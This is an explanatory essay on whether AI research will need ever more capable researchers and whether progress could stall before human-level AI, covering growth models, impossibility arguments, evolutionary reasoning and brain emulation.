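# Whether AI progress will need ever more capable researchers, and whether it could stall before human-level AI

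## Two claims about how AI progress could slow or stop

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved fast in recent years, partly because developers have used more computing power and partly because researchers have found better methods. People in the field disagree about how long this can last. Some expect AI to take over its own development and improve ever faster. Others expect each improvement to take more resources than the one before, and some doubt that people can build a machine as capable as themselves.

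Doubts about continued AI progress rest on two claims. The first is that each round of improvement in AI takes more skilled work, or stronger AI models to help with it, than the last. The second is that people, helped by AI weaker than themselves, may be unable to build AI that equals them. Either claim could be true without the other. Research could take steadily more effort and still reach human-level AI, or it could take little effort until it requires an idea that nobody can think of.

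The two claims apply to different stages of an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965, quoted in Salvaggio (2026), *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The ability claim casts doubt on the first stage, because people have to build the first such machine. The effort claim casts doubt on what happens afterwards. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the explosion may never come if ideas get harder to find, no matter how good the machine looking for them is.

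*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, finds that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no AI system known to the public sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

### What goes into AI research

Compute is the amount of calculation a task takes, or more loosely the chips that do the calculating. Training builds an AI model, the program at the core of an AI system, by adjusting its internal numbers using very large amounts of data. Inference is running a finished model to get answers or actions from it. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of AI performance, and it doubles when the compute needed halves.

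Cunningham and colleagues use a simple measure of algorithmic efficiency: the time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better methods cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled between nine and ten times.

Finding better methods takes compute, because the usual way to test an idea is to train a model with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. Research effort in AI therefore means the total input to research in a period: the researchers, the AI systems that do research, and the compute for experiments.

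### Effort and productivity

Research productivity is the proportional improvement that each unit of research effort produces. For example, suppose a family wants to cut its heating bill by 10% every year. In the first year it seals the gaps around the windows, which takes eight hours. In the second it insulates the loft, which takes sixteen. The family's productivity has halved, from 1.25% saved per hour to about 0.63%, but it has met its target both years by doubling its effort.

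So progress can stay steady while research productivity falls, provided that research effort keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as normal in older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, where stable growth has required more and more research. According to the effort claim, the same is true of AI. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, applies the claim to AI that improves itself, arguing that the AI becomes a better researcher but the effort needed for the next improvement probably rises too.

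Fast progress does not refute the claim. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, quotes an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is now improving its Claude models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Even if the estimate is right, the improvements may be getting more expensive. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has sped up while each unit of it has cost more than the last.

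### More researchers or better ones

In the third year the family needs a heat pump. Ten neighbours offer to help, but neither they nor the family know how to install one. The family needs someone with that skill, however many hours the neighbours work.

Evidence that a field needs more researchers is often treated as evidence that it needs better ones. The most popular figure comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, who found that the number of researchers needed to double the density of computer chips has grown more than 18-fold since the early 1970s. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), an opinion column in The Korea Times, cites it to argue that intelligence alone will not bring unlimited progress. That conclusion may well be right, but the figure counts researchers without measuring their ability. It would be the same if chip design had come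 to require eighteen times as much work of the same difficulty, or if it had become so hard that only a few of the researchers could do the crucial part. Other measures in the study have the same limitation. For cancer, according to MIT Sloan's summary, Bloom and his co-authors compared the years of life that research saved with the number of medical studies published, which doesn't show how able the researchers had to be.

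The "burden of knowledge" is more relevant. As a field solves its problems, new researchers have to learn more before they reach an unsolved one. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a range of circumstantial evidence that this is happening in science generally. This is a reason to want better-trained researchers, but it falls well short of showing that some ideas are beyond people, because longer schooling and narrower specialities can help people manage much of the extra learning.

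A company can run as many copies of an AI model as its chips allow, but copying adds researchers without making any of them more able. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent (a model that works through a task on its own) to a robot that picks only the low apples. One agent may match one person for a while, but two agents do not match two people, because the first has already picked the low apples. The highest apple a picker can get corresponds to the hardest idea that a given researcher or model can find, however long it searches, which we can call its reach. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, draws a similar lesson from experiments with groups of agents. More agents get through many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly. He adds that there is less experimental data than he would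 like.

People disagree about how much ability AI research demands. In an exchange under the LessWrong post *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI*, one participant suggests that AI could speed up the labour side of research tenfold by acting as fast, cheap junior staff who do large amounts of fairly banal work. The other replies that even fitting a new insight into a modern AI system takes knowledge of the whole system and a research taste that only senior people have. If the first participant is right, researchers' ability matters less than it seems to, at least for a good while, though he grants that the work must meet some minimum quality.

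However, when adding researchers achieves little, the reason may be a lack of time rather than a lack of ability. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because somebody has to identify, build and test each change, and several rounds of this have to happen one after another.

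### Slowing down, stalling and hitting a ceiling

In a slowdown, progress continues but each gain takes longer than the last. In a stall, progress stops or becomes so slow that human-level AI does not arrive on any timescale people plan for. The effort claim implies a slowdown, and only if effort grows too slowly to compensate.

How much progress slows depends on how steeply the required effort rises. Suppose researchers put in the same effort each year and the first gain takes a year. If every gain needs twice the work of the one before, the tenth takes 512 years. If every gain needs a tenth more work than the one before, the tenth takes less than two and a half years, and all ten together take about sixteen. The effort claim is true in both cases, but progress practically stalls in the first and slows only mildly in the second. Showing that AI research is getting harder therefore settles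 very little about whether progress will stall. Economists' growth equations are largely meant to measure how steeply the required effort rises.

Stronger AI could also supply the growing research effort itself. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, once AI can do all of AI research, better software alone could plausibly make progress faster and faster. This would be a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI's own contribution speeds up AI progress while human labour and compute stay the same. Progress can lack this acceleration without stalling. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, judges today's feedback from AI to AI research 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, but still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology.

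AI progress can stall when its inputs stop growing. If steady progress needs ever more effort, then it needs ever more chips, electricity, data, money or staff, and any of these could run short. A shortage does the most damage, and becomes a bottleneck, when other inputs cannot replace the missing one. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about an imaginary lab that replaces each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. The main lesson was that compute for experiments would probably still hold the lab back. Cunningham and colleagues work through a more extreme case, in which better algorithms help only if there is more training compute to run them on, so AI's capabilities stop rising once compute stops growing.

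Data is another possible bottleneck. Optimists answer that AI would generate most of its own training material, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. In a note for METR, two of the economics paper's authors review the possible bottlenecks and say that the evidence is not overwhelming for any of them. They do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

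Progress could also stall because nobody is able to find the next idea. More money or chips would not end this kind of stall unless they produced a more capable researcher or model. It follows from the ability claim but not from the effort claim. Under the effort claim, anyone who can pay for the work can still find the next idea, even if it takes a thousand times as much work as the last one.

Finally, there may be nothing better left to find. Some parts of AI are close to such a ceiling. If a piece of software already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, as in an example from Cunningham and colleagues, further work can at most double its speed. Researchers can work for years without any gain either because they have reached a ceiling or because they are missing an idea, so a lack of progress alone doesn't show which has happened. Rising effort before progress stops doesn't show that a ceiling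 is near, either.

### What counts as human-level

Whether AI could stall before it matches people depends on what matching people means. AI in 2026 is far better than most people at some tasks and poor at others. OpenAI has announced that its models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. The Korea Times contrasts this with fields such as cancer research, where results are slow and messy and AI is weaker. AI is similarly uneven at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues review developers' recent reports on their own models. In these reports, the models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but pass few of the complex debugging tasks.

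Good's ultraintelligent machine is a very high bar. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sets one nearly as high in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), where he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and calls it superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues define something narrower, AI that can make technological improvements on its own that are at least as good as human researchers' and cost no more. A system could meet that definition and still be bad at running a clinical trial. For the question of whether progress could stall, a sensible target in between is human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that skilled people do, at least as well as they do it.

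The words "nearly all" make the arrival of human-level AI depend on the tasks where AI is slowest to improve, so AI could progress quickly in mathematics and programming and still stall before reaching human level. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possibility in one of their models, where AI gets rapidly better at the narrow skills that improve AI, while the broader skills that the rest of the economy needs do not keep up.

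The ability claim also depends on how human-level AI is defined. If it means AI that matches an ordinary skilled professional, the best AI researchers are trying to build something less able than themselves, at least in their own field. But no single person on the team would equal an AI that matched the best expert in every field. The phrase "AI weaker than themselves" also no longer fits the models that help researchers, which are weaker than them at some parts of the work and stronger at others.

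### The kinds of evidence

Most of the evidence concerns effort. Economists have built growth models of what happens when ideas get harder to find, and most of these models treat all research effort as interchangeable. Historical evidence from industry, science and AI also compares the amount of effort with the results. The evidence on the ability claim includes arguments about whether a mind can, in principle, build its equal, a smaller group of models in which weaker researchers cannot reach some ideas, and direct tests in which AI agents and people attempt the same research problems. AI developers also report on how their own models contribute to research, but outsiders mostly cannot check this work. Projections of compute, money and staff help in judging whether these inputs will stop growing. Experts have also forecast when human-level AI will arrive, but each forecast defines it differently.

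## Arguments that humans can, or cannot, build a mind equal to their own

People argued about the ability claim long before AI could help with research, mostly from general facts about brains, evolution and computation. Some of these arguments concern whether a machine equal to a person is possible at all, and others whether people could build one within some period, such as a century. Progress could stall before human-level AI even if such AI is possible in principle, just as a flight to the Moon was possible in principle in 1900 but no amount of money would have bought one.

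### Whether building a mind requires understanding one

People credit the physicist Emerson Pugh with saying that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. A more complex brain can understand more, but there is also more of it to understand, so on this view no brain could ever understand itself. The human brain is certainly complex, with about 86 billion neurons, according to the Allen Institute, a brain research centre, and far more connections between them.

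However, the saying gives no reason why a brain's complexity should always exceed its ability to understand itself. It also assumes that one person must do all the understanding. No engineer understands every part of an airliner, but thousands of engineers who each understand some of it can build one. Neuroscientists could divide up the brain too, if its parts can be studied separately. And even if nobody ever understands the brain, that would prevent people from building a mind only if building one required such understanding, and parents produce children with minds without it.

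In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves respond to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass all human abilities by 2045. They argue that developers can't write the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and that a "complexity brake" slows progress towards it. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Their main example, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), is the brain. A closer look at it keeps revealing more variation, so its structure gets harder to understand as neuroscientists learn more.

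The complexity brake is a version of the effort claim, and Allen and Greaves accept that Kurzweil's singularity might one day occur. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* objects that their case is only qualitative. Allen and Greaves don't measure how fast researchers are progressing or how far they have to go, and both are needed to know whether researchers will miss a given date.

Their premise that software has to wait for neuroscience also looks weaker than it did in 2011. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, lists some later advances: AlexNet classified images far better than earlier programs in 2012, AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, and GPT-3 could translate text and write plausible news articles in 2020. The developers built these systems without first working out how a brain sees, plays or writes.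 None of the systems came close to human-level AI, so getting there might still require a deep theory of cognition. But anyone who thinks so now needs to explain which abilities require such a theory, and why those abilities differ from the ones that didn't.

### Claimed proofs that it cannot be done

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) go much further in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, where they claim to have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. A problem is intractable if the computing time it needs grows so quickly with its size that no realistic computer could solve the large cases.

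Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the proof before criticising it. An imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has a way of sampling situations paired with what people did in them. She wants an algorithm A, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves as a person might. Write B for all the possible behaviours and B_s for the human-like ones in a situation s. Her algorithm has to satisfy

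Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can be small, and it can shrink as the size of the problem, n, increases, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. So Ingenia only has to do slightly better than chance, and even her search for the algorithm is allowed to fail most of the time. The proof then needs three premises:

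1. Making human-like AI from data means solving Ingenia's problem.
2. A problem called Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. The solver receives samples of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise: either some short, efficient program predicts the label every time, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which.
3. A fast method for Ingenia's problem would also be a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance.

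The last premise might hold because somebody could give Ingenia's method the labelled inputs in place of human behaviour. Finding a program that beats guessing would show that a good short program exists, and repeated failure would show that none does. A fast method would therefore quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, so Ingenia's method cannot be fast.

Guerzhoy thinks the mistake is in swapping the data. The swap only works if Ingenia's method can learn from any data that a computer can generate in a reasonable time. Human behaviour is much more orderly than arbitrary data. A record of people playing chess, for example, contains moves that follow the rules of chess. A method that learns human behaviour might therefore fail on arbitrary labelled inputs, and then it would be no use for Perfect-vs-Chance.

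He also shows that the same argument would prove that machines cannot tractably learn some tasks they have already learned, such as labelling the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection of images. The mathematics stays the same if "human-like behaviour" is replaced with the correct labels for those pictures. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because the general class of such puzzles is intractable, even though some puzzles in the class have a structure that makes them easy.

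One idea for repairing the proof is that people can carry out nearly any algorithm, including the scrambling functions used in cryptography, so some human behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts this because people have small working memories and do such calculations on paper, and the intermediate steps may make the behaviour easier to learn. A repaired proof would also have to define human-like behaviour precisely and account for learning systems' built-in leanings towards certain patterns, which can make an otherwise hopeless search easy. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet had leanings that suit natural images.

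Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as a proof about human-level AI. The proof still shows that no method learns everything quickly, but computer scientists already knew that. Neerlandistiek (2024), in a report on a talk about the theorem, states that the result holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models", a condition the headline claim leaves out. Much of what AI researchers do is choose good assumptions of this kind. But Guerzhoy adds that he hasn't proved the opposite. Perhaps some set of built-in assumptions would make human-level AI learnable, and nobody will ever find it. AI progress would then stall in the way the ability claim predicts, and we can't currently use complexity theory to estimate how likely that is.

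In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue from physics and the mathematics of complex systems that humans cannot build a machine equal to the human mind. They say that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and that intelligent behaviour has to cope with open-ended environments that are "non-ergodic", which roughly means that past averages are a poor guide to the future. They reject the reply that a computer can in principle simulate any physical process. They also argue that rising benchmark scores are unreliable because of contaminated training data and badly constructed tests.

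Even if the criticism of benchmarks is entirely right, it doesn't show that anything is impossible. As for the main argument, a machine can equal a person's abilities without predicting what any person will do, just as two chess players can be evenly matched without foreseeing each other's moves. Human brains get by in the same environment that no model can capture exactly. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need to show that brains do something no artificial system could do, and the world's unpredictability alone doesn't establish this.

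### What evolution shows

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) concludes that people, who have foresight, should in principle be able to do the same much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a comparison with flight, noting that birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone had built an aeroplane.

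The fact that evolution produced human-level minds is a good reply to anyone who thinks no physical process could. It is much weaker evidence that people can do so soon. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine two ways of arguing from evolution's success that people could succeed too.

One way is to repeat the process by evolving programs on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power this would take from the number of neurons in the animal world. There are about 10^19 insects, and if each had a fruit fly's 10^5 neurons, they would have 10^24 in total. Other animals bring the total to perhaps 10^25. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, in one year of running time, would take between 10^31 and 10^44 calculations per second, although their inputs seem to give about 10^34 at the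 low end. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16. Ordinary computers had been getting ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, so another century at that rate would add about fifteen zeros, which is not enough.

Engineers who simulated evolution to produce intelligence could avoid a lot of waste, because much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as resistance to parasites. But Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether this would cut the computation needed by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five, and they doubt that the reduction would make the approach practical.

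The other way is to treat evolution's success as a sign that the problem isn't very hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some means of their own. This argument doesn't require enough computing power to simulate evolution. But it assumes that engineers are good enough at finding ideas to match whatever evolution achieved without extreme luck, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that this assumption needs separate support. The dispute over the ability claim is entirely about whether this assumption is true.

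Both versions also depend on intelligence having evolved without extreme luck, which our own existence may not show. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possible worlds, one where intelligence evolves on most planets that have life, and one where it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. Because of an observation selection effect, every civilisation in either world will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet; planets where it did not evolve have nobody to notice.

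How much the effect matters depends on an unsettled question about probability, which they illustrate with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who exist. If the coin landed heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. Seeing that your room is one of those ten therefore makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence that many people exist. That makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you see the room number, so the two factors cancel and you end up at even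 odds.

The Self-Indication Assumption overwhelmingly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be vastly more observers like us. Almost no biological evidence could outweigh this conclusion, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. The assumption also implies that anyone who gives even the slightest chance to there being infinitely many observers like us should be certain that there are. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, our existence doesn't help us tell whether intelligence evolves easily, so the evidence has to come from the details of how evolution went.

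Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same trait, offers evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but nothing guarantees that they will find it in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch a bucket of food. So the evolution of a crow's brain from the first simple nervous systems probably didn't require extraordinary luck.

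There is little evidence about the start or the end of that route. Nervous systems appeared only once, and the wormlike common ancestor may have had some rare feature that made its descendants' brains easy to improve. Only humans have reached human-level intelligence. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the step from crows and chimpanzees to humans is hard, or the common ancestor's brain was a lucky design. Shulman and Bostrom add that the lack of other human-level species is weak evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve, because the first such species tends to take over the niche and wipe out its rivals.

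The physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of evolution that intelligence arose on Earth by luck. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to have appeared earlier in the Earth's history, so it probably takes far longer than a planet usually has. But the timing also limits how many hard steps, each unlikely to happen in the time available, there could have been. Suppose people have one hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. They will report spending about the same time on each hard lock, however hard it was, and having about that much time left at the end. The Earth seems to have had around a billion years of habitable time left when humans appeared. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that if there had been seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as the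 Earth did. By the same reasoning, there was probably at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

This limits the number of hard steps but hardly limits how hard each one was. In the successful reports, a lock that takes a million years on average looks the same as one that takes ten hours. One extremely improbable step between apes and humans would fit the evidence, and could be enough to stop engineers as well if they had to find the same thing. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the Self-Sampling Assumption gives a mixed picture, with perhaps moderate support for the evolutionary argument. That seems fair, but it supports only the claim that a very long search can solve the problem, not any estimate of when it will be solved.

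### Training a mind or copying one

Modern AI developers also rely on search. They choose a kind of network, a measure of success and a method of adjusting the network, and training then finds settings that score well. Developers can therefore build something they don't understand, which is the main reason Pugh's saying, even if true, doesn't settle whether humans can build a mind equal to their own.

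People training an AI still have to recognise success. That is easy in Go, where anybody who knows the rules can see who won, even if AlphaGo would easily beat them. Much skilled work is harder to judge. The value of a research strategy may take years to become clear, and a training process can't wait years for each adjustment. Shulman and Bostrom note that in evolutionary search, evaluating the candidates usually takes the most computation. So training weakens the ability claim without removing it. People don't need to know how a mind works, but they do need to find a training method that works and tell good results from bad ones.

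If Anyone Builds It, a website that warns about superintelligence, predicts that researchers will overcome the remaining obstacles because they have been good at it so far. It also says that nobody knows how many obstacles there are or how long each will take. The record is impressive, but it includes only the obstacles that researchers have overcome. The website also reports that private investment in AI was more than twenty times higher in 2025 than in 2012 and that the number of research teams had grown sixfold. Those figures are grounds for optimism if the growth continues, but they fit equally well with the claim that progress takes ever more effort.

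Brain emulation avoids the search. It means simulating a particular brain closely enough that the simulation behaves roughly as the person would. Chalmers's argument for it has three premises: the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate that machine before long, and an emulation would be AI. Critics have disputed all three. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain uses quantum processes that no ordinary algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that people could then build an artificial system that uses those processes too. The philosopher John Searle argues that an emulation might not have a mind. That may matter a great deal for other reasons, but it doesn't affect whether AI progress could stall, because that depends on what work the AI can do.

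A harder question is how much the builders would have to know. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, answers Allen and Greaves by pointing out that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this reply. As AI Impacts summarises their article, even a good scan has to be completed with knowledge of how the parts behave, and scientists have little of that. Both sides have a point. Emulating a brain doesn't require a theory of thought, but it does require an accurate account of neurons and their connections, since small errors across 86 billion neurons might add up and leave the emulation unable to think.

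Work on brain emulation is at an early stage. The Science Museum's *the most complete map of a brain is unveiled today* describes the mapping of a piece of brain that one of the scientists compares to a grain of sand. The researchers had thought that inhibitory cells simply suppressed their neighbours' activity, but the map showed that these cells can be highly selective about which ones they target. This is a small example of the complexity brake, but patient, well-funded work keeps producing such discoveries. Overcoming the obstacles to emulation therefore seems to depend more on effort than on cleverer people, though it could still take a very long time.

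### Chalmers's argument and its obstacles

Chalmers uses emulation and evolution to support the first step of a longer argument:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

The last step is Good's intelligence explosion, which economists' growth models test better than philosophy can. Only the first two steps bear on whether AI could stall before human level. Human-level AI would have to do nearly all the work that skilled people do, which an average human can't. So AI could complete Chalmers's first step and still need to get at least part of the way through the second to reach human level.

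To support the second step, Chalmers defines an extendible method as one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction makes human-level minds but isn't extendible, since doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either. Past a certain point, copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent, although many fast copies might help to find another method. Chalmers thinks that programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are all extendible, because developers can nearly always improve a program or train it further.

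This argument is plausible but partly circular. People have always managed to improve a method so far, but that doesn't show that the next improvement is easy, and an easy improvement might still be too small to matter.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, disputes another argument that AI will cross the human range quickly, which is that the slowest and cleverest people have almost identical brains, so the gap between them must be small. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank may barely move, but fixing it might take only an afternoon because nearly all the design work is already in the car. Someone who has built an equally slow car of their own may be two centuries of work away from a rocket car. If harmful mutations cause much of the difference between people, then people are like a group of rocket cars, some of them broken, and their similarity tells us little about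 how hard it is to design a better mind.

Chalmers acknowledges three possible obstacles to his argument. Intelligence could have an upper limit close to the human level, though he thinks this unlikely because it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach it. Returns could diminish, so that each generation of AI improves on the last by less. Finally, an ability that improves itself, such as programming, might not improve the other abilities that people care about. This last obstacle is serious for human-level AI, which needs nearly all of those abilities.

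The obstacle closest to the ability claim is what Chalmers calls a failure of takeoff, where more intelligent systems are possible but humans aren't intelligent enough to create them. He gives little weight to the idea that our capacity to create intelligence runs out just at the human level. That would be an odd coincidence if the limit had nothing to do with us, but a limit that depends on the builder's own intelligence could well fall near ours. However, people already build machines that beat them at Go and chess, so no general law prevents a designer from making something better than itself at a given task. A defender of the ability claim has to argue that doing nearly everything at once is different. Perhaps it is, but none of the arguments from principle shows this.

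Even if every step of Chalmers's argument holds, it shows only that superintelligence will come unless there are "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others. These include wars, a decision to stop and a lack of resources, though he notes that a lack of resources could also be counted as a lack of capacity in the first place. A shortage of chips or money could therefore halt AI research without contradicting Chalmers. Prinz, another philosopher, thinks the most serious problem with the argument is that human life may end long before the advances it predicts.

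He uses "before long" to mean within centuries. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He based that estimate on his overall judgement of the field. The argument itself would be just as sound if AI research stalled for a hundred years and then recovered.

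## Growth models that count all research effort alike

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how fast technology improves when ideas get harder to find. He wrote it to explain growth in whole economies, and others have since applied it to AI. The equation makes the effort claim precise enough to calculate, for example, how long the next improvement takes if research effort stops growing.

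### Jones's equation

In the notation of Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the equation is

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

In the simplest application to AI, A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ, which lies between 0 and 1, accounts for the progress lost when researchers repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort brings only 41% more progress.

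The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate = δ × R^λ / A^β

If β is zero, past progress doesn't affect how much effort the next 10% improvement takes. If β and λ are both 1, doubling AI's efficiency doubles the effort needed to improve it by another 10%.

R is a single total, so enough weak researchers always add up to a strong one. Everything in this section depends on that assumption, which Tadepalli finds implausible for AI research.

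For growth to stay steady, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. When efficiency doubles, A^β rises by a factor of 2^β, so effort has to double β/λ times to keep pace. Conversely, each doubling of effort supports λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β

If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time effort doubles, and if r is 0.5, efficiency doubles once for every two doublings of effort. When effort grows by the same percentage every year, cumulative effort (all the research done so far) doubles as often as yearly effort does, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

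### If research effort stops growing

Tadepalli estimates that the number of staff at the leading AI laboratories has grown by 0.86 log points a year since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, or by a factor of about 2.4 (e^0.86) each year. Suppose that research effort has always grown at this rate, nobody duplicates anyone's work (so λ is 1), and r is also 1.

In that case, earlier teams were so much smaller that all past research adds up to only about 1.16 years of work at today's level (1/0.86). Cumulative effort and efficiency both double every 0.8 years.

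Suppose the laboratories stop growing and research continues at today's rate. To double efficiency again, they have to do as much research as has been done so far, which takes about 1.2 years. There is then twice as much past research to match, so the next doubling takes 2.3 years and the one after that 4.7. Ten doublings take about 1,190 years in total. If effort had kept growing, they would have taken 8 years, but the laboratories would have needed about 1,000 times today's staff by the end.

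So harder ideas alone never stop progress in this model. Research accumulates even when yearly effort is constant, and efficiency rises with it without limit. But if inputs stop growing, progress can become so slow that it has stalled for practical purposes. Laboratories with constant inputs would reach human-level AI in 36 years, within a single career, if it were five doublings away, but nobody now alive would see it if it were ten doublings away.

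These figures are rough. If effort grew more slowly before 2022, past research amounts to more than 1.16 years of today's work, and the doublings after a freeze take longer. Staff numbers also leave out the compute used for experiments.

Jones used the same reasoning for whole economies. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Jones's equation rules out even exponential growth in technology if the population is constant. Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially because the population had too. AI laboratories can't multiply their staff by 1,000 every eight years for long, so continued progress at today's pace would eventually need some other source of effort.

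### When AI supplies the effort

AI itself could be that source. Ord describes the usual way of putting this into the equation, which is to set research effort equal to the compute available for AI researchers, C, multiplied by efficiency:

R = C × A

If AI becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

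With the number of chips fixed, the path of growth depends on r. If r is above one, meaning λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as AI improves, and this acceleration is self-sustaining. If r is exactly one, growth continues at a constant rate, and if r is below one, growth slows.

If AI researchers double the total amount of research ever done and r is 2, efficiency doubles twice, so the same chips can run four times as many researchers. Doubling cumulative research again in the same time would take only twice as many, so the next round goes faster. If r is 0.5, efficiency rises by only 41%, so the workforce grows by less than the required doubling and the next round takes longer.

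The table below compares this with the frozen laboratories. It shows how many years ten doublings of efficiency take, assuming that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes one year in every case. Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Research effort stays constant | AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 350,000 | about 1,020 |
| 0.8 | about 4,200 | about 25 |
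| 1 | about 1,020 | 10 |
| 2 | about 75 | about 3.3 |

AI can still improve a lot with an r below one, the value people often treat as the line between explosion and disappointment. With an r of 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last, but AI still becomes a thousand times as efficient in about 25 years without any new chips.

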